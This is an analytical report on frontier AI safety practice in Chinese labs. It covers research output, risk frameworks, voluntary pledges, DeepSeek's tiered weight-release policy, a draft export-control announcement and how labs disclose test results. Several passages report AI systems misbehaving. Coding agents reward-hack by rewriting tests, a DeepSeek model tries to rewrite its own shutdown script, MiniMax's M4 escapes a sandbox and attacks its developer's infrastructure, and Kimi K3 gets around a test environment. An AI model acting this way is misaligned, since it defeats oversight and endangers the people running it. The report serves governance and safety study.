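Foreign labs use many of the same techniques against frontier risks. Alibaba mainly used them to comply with Chinese rules, and Concordia AI found no discussion of catastrophic risks in the report. This supports Channing Lee's view that content control comes first, at least for Alibaba in early 2025. Alibaba could also use a tool such as RedChain to generate requests for help with malware.

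Much less is public about safety staff at Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. DeepSeek has the ethics committee that the trial rules require, but the committee reviews projects and does not do research. In a small start-up, the engineers who train a model may also do its safety work. The lack of a separate safety department is therefore weaker evidence that safety work is neglected at DeepSeek or Moonshot than at Tencent, which has the staff and money to create one.

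### Who does the research

Published research is easier to count than staff. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers on frontier safety a month over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia's 2026 edition identified 28 key groups and counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Monthly output has almost quadrupled in about two years. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, but that range is too wide for more than a rough comparison.

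Universities do most of China's AI safety research, hosting 20 of the 28 key groups. Companies account for at most eight, and probably fewer, because some of those eight are likely to be state institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about one paper in ten. The number of groups may understate companies' contribution, since their researchers also write papers with academics. Even so, a rise in Chinese safety papers is weak evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot is spending more on safety.

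No reliable total exists for safety funding, because companies do not report it separately and official statistics on charitable giving do not track it. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023, just under 10% of all giving, but nobody knows how much of that went to AI safety. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the funding for independent safety researchers as "basically no money".

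Political control helps explain this shortage. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also states that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. Corvino argues that these rules and the way funding works favour established institutions. In the United States, by contrast, much early AI safety research depended on private donors willing to back an unpopular idea for years.

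Universities have filled part of the gap. In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI launched a safety hub that plans to bring in foreign researchers and send students abroad. But academics on institutional career tracks may avoid politically sensitive safety questions, even when the government supports the field. When Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety about *AI 2027*, an American scenario of rapid AI progress, the professor called it "too political". One conversation cannot show how common that attitude is.

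### What company researchers study

Some company research addresses hard problems in frontier safety. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiments, a weak model stood in for the human supervisor and a strong model for the advanced system. The team had two strong models argue about a question. The weak model learned from the debate and could then give better feedback when it supervised the strong model's training. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the method was especially helpful with groups of small models.

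In a related study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, people judged criticisms of an AI system's answer, or criticisms of those criticisms, instead of the answer itself. They often found this easier and did it more accurately. The models were poor at criticising their own work in this way, so the method still needs people.

Neither study would help a company pass the CAC's content tests or bring in customers soon. They are evidence that Chinese companies let some staff work on long-term safety problems, though a paper does not show that the company uses the method on its products.

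DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to its business. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered the company's methods for reducing it in agents. Developers often train an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks, for instance with a point for every program that passes a set of tests. Reward hacking occurs when the agent finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. A coding agent might rewrite the tests so that a broken program passes. Developers can make this harder by keeping a second set of tests that the agent cannot access and withholding the reward when the two sets give different results.

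Reward hacking matters for frontier safety because a model that learns to cheat its graders may also learn to cheat its safety tests. It is also a commercial problem, since customers will not pay for an agent that fakes its results. DeepSeek would therefore have good reason to work on it even if no official had asked for frontier safety. Tests for biological misuse have no such commercial benefit, so they would be better evidence of what a lab does for safety alone.

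### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the most detailed Chinese rules for handling frontier risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from frontier models.

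The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level of risk, and a red line marks a level that nobody should accept. The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

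Assessors place a model in a zone by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where it will run. Suppose a model can guide a novice through part of making a pathogen. If the developer offers it only to vetted biologists through a monitored service, few dangerous people can reach it. Publishing the weights carries far more risk, because anyone can then use the same ability and remove the safeguards.

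The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework. They used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers took this as one sign that Chinese methods were moving closer to British and American ones. No model crossed a red line in this first round, but some were in the yellow zone, for example because of their ability to persuade or manipulate people.

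The red line is the most demanding part of the framework because it requires a developer to stop. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had earlier proposed a less strict principle, that capability and safety should rise together along a 45-degree line. Under that principle, a lab could keep building stronger models as long as its safeguards kept pace. Labenz thinks China is now clearly below that 45-degree line, with capability ahead of safety, and found that Chinese experts largely agreed.

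The framework is voluntary, so a company that crosses a red line doesn't break any rule. That would change only if Zhou's working group at TC260 turned the red lines into a standard and the CAC made the standard part of filing.

### Promises at home and abroad

Chinese companies have made three sets of public promises about AI safety since May 2024. The earliest, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, is the most specific about severe risks. Companies from around the world promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to define the level of risk it would not accept, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

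| Promise | Chinese companies | Main content | Who follows up | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Publish a framework with risk limits, and stop if a model exceeds them | No body with power to enforce it | No published framework from any of the three by August 2026 |
| AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu | Fund safety teams, test models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open, do frontier safety research | CAICT, which asked for details by March 2025 | More research, but few published test results |
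| Revised version, July 2025 | Several signatories, but not DeepSeek | Slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation | China AI Safety and Development Association | No clear change in company practice |

Most large Chinese labs, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not sign the Seoul commitments. The three that signed have not done what they promised. Labenz suspects that companies and officials in China both see setting standards as the government's job, and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own. If so, the political system is discouraging a safety measure that no one has forbidden.

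There are simpler explanations than Chinese politics for the failure to publish limits. Critics can hold a company to a limit it has published, and nobody penalised the companies that missed the deadline. Compliance has also been patchy outside China, and Labenz notes that even Anthropic removed firm if-then commitments from its safety policy. Chinese politics may still have made publication less likely.

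The AI Industry Alliance's December 2024 commitments had a more active sponsor. CAICT, which works closely with the Alliance, asked signatories for details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risks, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as models. Unlike the Seoul text, the Alliance's commitments put little emphasis on defining a level of risk at which a company must stop.

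Without such a limit, it is hard to say when a company has broken its promise. A signatory that funds a team of five and runs some attacks on its models has arguably complied. The pledge to be more open is easier to check, and the companies have done badly on it. China Economic Review reported in 2026 that Chinese AI firms had published safety test results for only 3.6% of the models they had released since 2021, based on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Companies can test models without publishing the results, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, which had promised rigorous testing a year earlier, did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model.

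Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a coalition of universities, state-backed labs and government-linked think tanks, and its members describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. In October 2025 AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so it has access to experts who can test models, but it is poorly equipped to check whether 17 companies keep the commitments.

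DeepSeek did not join the revised commitments, and its reasons are not public. State investors still backed it in 2026. This suggests that declining a voluntary safety pledge is less risky for a company than ignoring a rule on political content, and that officials did not treat the pledge as a test of loyalty.

### The state as sponsor and substitute

State-linked bodies have sponsored frontier AI safety work in China. CAICT organised the companies' main domestic pledge, and public universities train many of the researchers whom companies could later hire. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced safety research, tests and a framework, although safety is not its stated focus. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes the laboratory's primary aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry. This evidence suggests that state backing can promote safety work, because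 private companies had produced no comparable framework when the laboratory published its own.

When the sponsors say "safety", they do not always mean frontier safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1, found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, also corrected his earlier view that CAICT's safety tests had shrunk to little more than hallucination, because he had missed its detailed assessments of coding models. CAICT's work still mixes political content with technical dangers.

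State-funded work can also replace work that companies would otherwise do themselves. A start-up can use a published deception-detection method for free, which is an efficient way to share the cost of basic research. It can also cite the Shanghai framework and national standards when asked why it has no rules of its own. The Seoul signatories' failure to publish frameworks is consistent with companies relying on state rules in this way, but it does not prove that state activity caused the failure.

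Only a lab's own staff can routinely test its unreleased models, change how it trains them or stop its agents from misusing their access. A professor at Tsinghua can study a model once its weights are public, but needs the lab's permission to test it before then. ByteDance's department is important because it puts many people inside a frontier lab to do this work, which state-funded papers and frameworks cannot replace.

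## Decisions to release or hold back a model

Holding back a finished model is probably the biggest sacrifice a safety team can ask of a lab. The lab has already paid for the training, and a rival may launch within weeks. Most Chinese labs also publish open weights, which helps their business and serves national policy, so a lab that keeps its weights private for safety reasons may lose official goodwill as well as users.

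### Why a lab cannot take weights back

A lab that publishes a model's weights can later delete its download page but not the copies people have made, and neither the lab nor a regulator can see where those copies have gone or how people have changed them. The downloaded weights also do not include the filters used on a hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a late November 2026 test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

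### Why Beijing and the companies favour open weights

Xi Jinping recommitted China to open source in a July 2026 speech in which he also called for human control of AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes the policy largely to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which he thought put it two years behind. When a lab publishes a model's weights, developers around the world can improve the model for free. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to it, which weakens Nvidia's hold on AI software.

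The policy also has a security motive. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. Open models also increase China's influence abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

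Companies also have commercial reasons for releasing or holding back models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after seeing how famous DeepSeek's R1 became. Openness also helps a Chinese company win trust in the United States, where, in Li's words, "people just don't accept your API". ByteDance, however, keeps its main Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue.

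The Alibaba dispute shows why a decision to withhold weights is hard to interpret. Once weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut the developer's price. A lab that withholds its weights and sells API access may therefore earn more, even if it gives safety as the reason.

### The Chinese debate about dangerous weights

Some people in the industry think publishing weights does little harm. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten national security, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is less convincing about criminal groups than about hostile states, because a criminal group might need only one copy of the model on rented chips to find security flaws in a hospital's software.

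Others expect Beijing to change course as the models improve. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that open models were approaching Anthropic's Mythos in cyber and biological risk (Shen, 2026). He said China might then decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release.

Chinese legal scholars mostly propose tiered rules for releasing models instead of a blanket ban. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers register ordinary open-source technology, put frontier technology through security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep technology vital to national security closed. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a list of models banned from publication. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work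 out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find security flaws in computer systems. Huang's proposal is based on what a model can do, and Chen's on how much the technology matters to the nation. DeepSeek and the commerce ministry have since drawn up rules that differ in much the same way.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". The policy, a frontier safety framework, covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek had previously promised rigorous testing but published little, so the policy is a considerable change.

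DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service (website and API) and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the filters it uses on its own servers.

The tests measure what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) gives the example of deception, where DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does. This distinction is more useful for loss of control than for bioweapons, because a model that never volunteers pathogen instructions is still dangerous if it gives them to someone who asks.

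DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
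| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area rather than by an overall ranking. This is sensible, because a model with mediocre general scores could still be the best in the world at virology. Reaching L3 in even one area triggers the strictest conditions.

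DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first version of the framework appeared in 2025. This is good evidence that state backing can promote safety, since a framework from a state-backed laboratory has influenced a private company's release rules within about 18 months. European law may also have influenced them, since "systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and DeepSeek has users in Europe.

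If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability. The policy doesn't prevent DeepSeek from selling API access to a model whose weights it withholds, provided that the hosted service passes a separate assessment. Offering only API access may be safer, but it could also be more profitable. Refusing to either release a model's weights or sell access to it would be much better evidence that DeepSeek puts safety first, but the policy is too new to have produced such a case.

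### The ethics committee

DeepSeek's ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

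The veto held by DeepSeek's committee gives safety staff a formal way to stop a release, which ByteDance's new safety department is not publicly known to have. But the veto depends on members being willing to use it, and product and operations staff have an interest in launching. The national ethics review rules call for members from outside the organisation, but everyone on the committee works for the company, except for outside experts who, according to published descriptions, can be invited when necessary.

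Outsiders will also find it hard to check the committee's decisions. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. The model card, the technical description that accompanies a release, will list the risks DeepSeek assessed and explain why it went ahead. Readers could learn that the committee found the margin sufficient, but not how large it was. Liu (刘) doubts whether companies will keep to such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

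### Tiers that move with rivals' models

A model's tier depends on how it compares with its competitors, so the tier can change even if the model does not. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the best closed model scores 80 and DeepSeek's new model scores 70. DeepSeek's model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. A month later, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment, although its score is still 70.

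The top tier moves in the same way. If the best closed model scores 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 would be in L3. If an American lab then launched a model that scored 95, the DeepSeek model would fall to L2 and no longer need a documented safety margin.

There is a reasonable argument for this design. If criminals can already download a model that scores 75, publishing another that scores 70 gives them little new. DeepSeek would lose users by withholding it, without making anyone much safer. Companies and governments elsewhere also make similar comparisons, because experts have not agreed on absolute limits.

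The argument fails when several labs use it. Each can publish weights for a model as capable as the best open one, so the least careful lab sets the limit for all of them. A second dangerous model can also add risk if it is cheaper to run, easier to modify or better at languages that the existing one handles badly. The standard assessment for L1 might catch an extremely dangerous model, but the published descriptions do not give a fixed capability level at which it would.

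The comparison could also make DeepSeek more cautious if American labs kept their strongest models for internal use. ChinaTechNews describes the closed models in the comparison as those available through an API, so the public frontier would then rise more slowly and more of DeepSeek's models would reach L3.

### What Announcement No. 48 changes

Labs must separately comply with China's export rules to serve foreign users. Announcement No. 48 of the commerce and science ministries (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*) proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The ministries issued it on 16 October 2026 and took comments until 15 November.

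The new catalogue is a draft, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, can require registration in other cases. The duty also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished by 16 October.

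The registration form mainly covers who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it will cost. These items suit a licence to a single foreign company better than the release of weights that anyone can download. Safety test results are not among the main items.

A large model would fall into the restricted category if it met any one of three thresholds. One is more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The others are 10^26 calculations used to train the model and a place in the global top ten.

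Under the draft, a model of any size can face export limits because of its training data. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data". Both are official categories of sensitive information. The draft would also ban the export of AI agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

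The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| First release of open weights | Automatic licence |
| The company's own computing centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | The company must apply for a licence |

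A first open-weight release of a restricted model would therefore need a licence. The exemption for public technology covers only weights that a lab has already published. But the company would get the licence almost at once. MOFCOM's spokesperson, in answers carried by ifeng, listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that qualify for automatic licences, and said companies could in effect export as soon as they reported (即报即出). Until the catalogue is final, the lab registers instead of applying for a licence.

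For frontier safety, this order is backwards. A lab that installs a model for one Malaysian bank knows who has it and can set conditions in the contract, yet it faces a heavier procedure than a lab that publishes the weights for everyone, including criminals. Publication would also put the weights in the public domain, permanently outside the controls. A company that no longer wanted to apply for a licence for each foreign customer could publish its model instead.

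The order makes more sense if the purpose is to keep valuable know-how in China while spreading Chinese models abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, as saying that such a catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. In the same article, an industry researcher describes the AI controls as a way to prevent proliferation. MOFCOM's spokesperson likewise said the ministry's first reason for listing AI technologies was to keep AI safe and under human control.

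The draft comes closest to a safety test in its entries on cyberattack skills. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The effect on model releases depends largely on whether officials apply these entries only to specialised tools or also to general models with the same skills. If they include general models, many strong coding models could fall under the ban, which would stop labs from publishing their weights. Beijing's support for open source makes it more likely that officials will apply the entries only to specialised tools.

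API access remains the largest gap. The content filing rules do not apply to a service that only foreigners can use, and the export draft does not cover API access. A Chinese lab could therefore offer a dangerous model to customers abroad without either set of rules requiring a check first.

### Two models and two tests

Suppose a lab that has adopted DeepSeek's policy wants to publish the weights of two models. The larger has 2.8 trillion parameters and is good at office work. The smaller has 1 trillion, and its training data included a lot of biology. Both have 50 billion active parameters (those used to process any given token) and were trained on 40 trillion tokens.

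Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying active parameters by tokens and then by six. Here that gives 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12), or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the export threshold.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 operations | 1.2 × 10^25 operations |
| Global top ten | No | No |
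| Export draft | Restricted because of its size; automatic licence for open weights | Not restricted |
| Results of the risk tests | Below the best open model in all four areas | Equal to the best closed model in biology |
| DeepSeek's policy | L1: publish after the standard assessment | L3: publish only with a documented safety margin |

The two tests produce opposite results. The export rules add paperwork for the model with no unusual dangers but don't cover the smaller one, which might help someone make a pathogen. If the smaller model reached the global top ten, the draft rules would cover it, but its developer would automatically get a licence to publish the weights. In this example, only the company's own policy could keep the dangerous weights off the internet.

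Size and compute are still somewhat useful as warning signs, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and officials can check a parameter count more easily than a biology test. A regulator could use them to decide which models need safety testing, but the draft uses them to classify models as valuable technology and requires no test results.

### How companies influenced the export rules

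Officials had considered stricter limits. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Cheung and Wang add that officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

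The October draft is much milder, at least for ordinary sales. Foreign customers can keep using Chinese models through APIs and apps, and open-weight releases get an automatic licence. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers who took part in the consultations, told 玉渊谭天 that the technical limits had changed since a first draft some months earlier, and that the text now reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. MOFCOM's spokesperson also said the ministries had listened to the main companies.

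Neither the lawyers nor the ministry said what the companies had objected to. The exemptions protect how these companies earn money and win users abroad, which suggests that they had objected to limits on that business. Limits on API access would have hurt MiniMax, which makes much of its revenue overseas, and limits on open weights would have made it harder for Zhipu to win trust in America. The lawyers said companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

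As with the generative AI rules of 2023, companies seem to have had real influence. They used it mainly to protect their exports, and there is no sign in the public accounts that any of them asked for safety tests before open-weight releases.

Registration itself has not caused long delays so far. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), news that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licences came on 22 October, six days after the announcement. The source was 玉渊谭天, which has an interest in making the rules look easy. But if registration is that quick, it puts very little burden on a lab and gives officials almost no time to examine a model.

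### Three releases in late 2026

Labs can limit the danger of a release by changing its timing, the model's training or who gets access. Three Chinese labs did so in the autumn and winter of 2026.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Staging gives a developer time to see how people misuse a hosted model before it publishes the weights, but this is useful only if evidence of serious misuse would stop the next stage. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in stages, launching it on 16 July 2026 and uploading the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. An eleven-day gap that ended early looks more like a launch plan than a safety check, although Moonshot could have stopped the upload if something had gone badly wrong.

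To limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

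Even so, this comes closer to putting safety first than most of what Chinese labs have done. Moonshot gave up some performance that security companies would pay for, and no Chinese rule required it to. Political motives could still have played a part. The export draft, which would ban malicious-code technology, came out only a week before the launch, too late to affect training. But officials had been consulting leading companies about it since the first half of the year. Kimi K3 had also embarrassed Moonshot by getting around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

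Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, twelve days after the launch. Unlike a filter, changes to training data still affect a model after people download it. But a skilled team could restore some of what Moonshot had removed by training the model further on hacking material.

MiniMax found more alarming abilities in M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters that it launched in early December. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, relays the company's account of what M4 did in testing and during training:

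- It broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
- It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code.
- It combined several flaws to escape a sandbox, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

MiniMax strengthened its internal security and restricted some abilities in the public version of M4. It plans to provide those abilities separately to a few approved research institutions in China. The company deserves some credit for disclosing results that a competitor or regulator could use against it. How long the restrictions last depends on whether MiniMax built them into the model or only filters its hosted service.

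Safety and a political demand were both reasons to limit the full version of M4 to Chinese institutions. Having fewer users lowers the risk that a criminal gets hold of the model's hacking skills. But a security laboratory in Singapore could use those skills to repair software just as well as one in Shanghai, so safety alone does not explain why MiniMax excluded every foreign institution. The draft restrictions on exporting vulnerability-finding technology do explain it.

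## What the labs publish, and what outside testers find

MiniMax's account of M4 was unusual because Chinese labs seldom publish the results of testing their models for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can count the few results the labs do publish, and can also test the models.

### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For each release, the researchers looked for a published safety result that they could match to that model. Based on the main totals reported by China Economic Review, 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result for the specific model.

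| What the company published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| A safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| *Of these, available at or before launch* | *9* | *1.1%* |

It is sensible to require that results match models, because an old result may not hold for a new version. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also noted whether companies had run their final tests on the version they released. Timing matters too, and for 22 of the 31 models, the result came only after launch.

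The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so many must be small variants, such as the same model in another size. A lab has little reason to repeat every safety test on each variant, so the share of major models with a published result is probably well above 3.6%. But even if only one release in ten was a major new model, and all 31 results belonged to those 86 models, only 36% of them would have a published result, and about 10% would have had one by launch.

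The count does not measure how much testing companies did in private. A published result may concern offensive remarks rather than weapons, so a lab could be among the 31 without having tested for frontier risk. The 3.6% figure alone is not evidence that Chinese labs publish less than American ones, because American labs also release small variants without new tests.

### Who sees the results

A Chinese lab has four main ways to disclose what it knows about a model's safety, and each has different readers.

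| Channel | Main readers | Typical content | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment for a filing | The CAC and its local offices | Content test scores, signed by managers | No |
| CAICT assessment | Business customers and officials | Results in categories that CAICT chooses | Partly |
| Technical report, model card or journal paper | Developers and researchers | Mostly performance, sometimes safety scores | Yes |
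| Listing document | Investors and stock exchanges | Legal and commercial risks | Yes |

The CAC announces which services have completed filing but not how they scored. A lab could attach tests for biological misuse to its report, and the public would not know. Since companies are in weekly contact with the CAC, officials may well know more about the labs' frontier testing than the public does. But the filing rules give a lab no reason to volunteer such results.

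CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invites companies to register their models for voluntary assessment. According to ChinAI, it planned to test them in June and July 2026, then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so a certificate is better evidence about the model that earned it than about the industry.

Listing documents help show who owns a company but contain little about what its models can do. However, Hong Kong law requires listed companies to disclose information likely to move their share price materially, so a serious accident at Zhipu or MiniMax could become public. DeepSeek is private and has no such duty.

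### DeepSeek's private tests and its *Nature* paper

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks. The tests covered the models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so a count of published results would miss this work. But one anonymous source is weak evidence that the tests were thorough, and DeepSeek is not known to have changed any release because of them.

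Later that month DeepSeek published a paper about its R1 model in the journal *Nature*, with a safety report in the supplementary material. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better when its risk control system screened the conversation. It also acknowledged that people could get around R1's refusals, and that the model's reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable. The safety report covered refusals, bias, different languages and resistance to manipulation, but not the frontier tests that the newspaper had described.

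*Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek had added details about safety and training data in response to the journal's reviewers. The supplementary material has since become a source for others, including the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment of the company's disclosures by Stanford University's CRFM research centre. DeepSeek evidently had safety results and was free to publish at least some of them. It did so eight months after anyone could download the model, when reviewers for a journal whose approval it wanted asked for more.

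### Reasons to test and stay silent

No Chinese rule requires a lab to publish its safety results. Publishing them takes staff time and gives critics material, which is why many companies would choose not to even without political pressure.

Admitting that a model is dangerous also carries a political risk. The 2023 generative AI rules make providers responsible for what their models produce. If Zhipu published a finding that its model gave useful answers about pathogens, it would create written evidence against itself while it waits for approval to list in Shanghai. Reporting the same finding confidentially might earn it credit for candour. The size of this risk is a guess, because no Chinese lab is publicly known to have been punished for publishing a test result.

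Secrecy rules cover some results. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have restricted publishing software flaws before a fix is available, and have forbidden giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. MiniMax could therefore announce that M4 had found serious flaws in open-source code, but it could not freely send the details to a foreign safety institute as proof. The regulations don't prevent a lab from publishing its model's score on a hacking test.

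Disclosure can also drive away customers. A business may avoid a model if its developer admits the model sometimes resists being shut down, and choose one whose developer never checked. A lab that documents strong hacking skills in its model could also give the US government an argument for adding the lab to its export blacklist, which has included Zhipu since January 2025.

Labs publicise dangerous abilities when these make a model look impressive, as Zhipu and MiniMax did with their models' hacking skills. Neither company can have been very afraid of sanctions or of Chinese officials. Commercial interest explains what labs publish better than secrecy does, since a high hacking score advertises a model in a way that a high rate of failed safeguards doesn't.

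### Government tests of hacking skills

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 but before it published the weights, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the model's hacking skills. They found it well behind the newest American models (CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 tasks and K3 in none.

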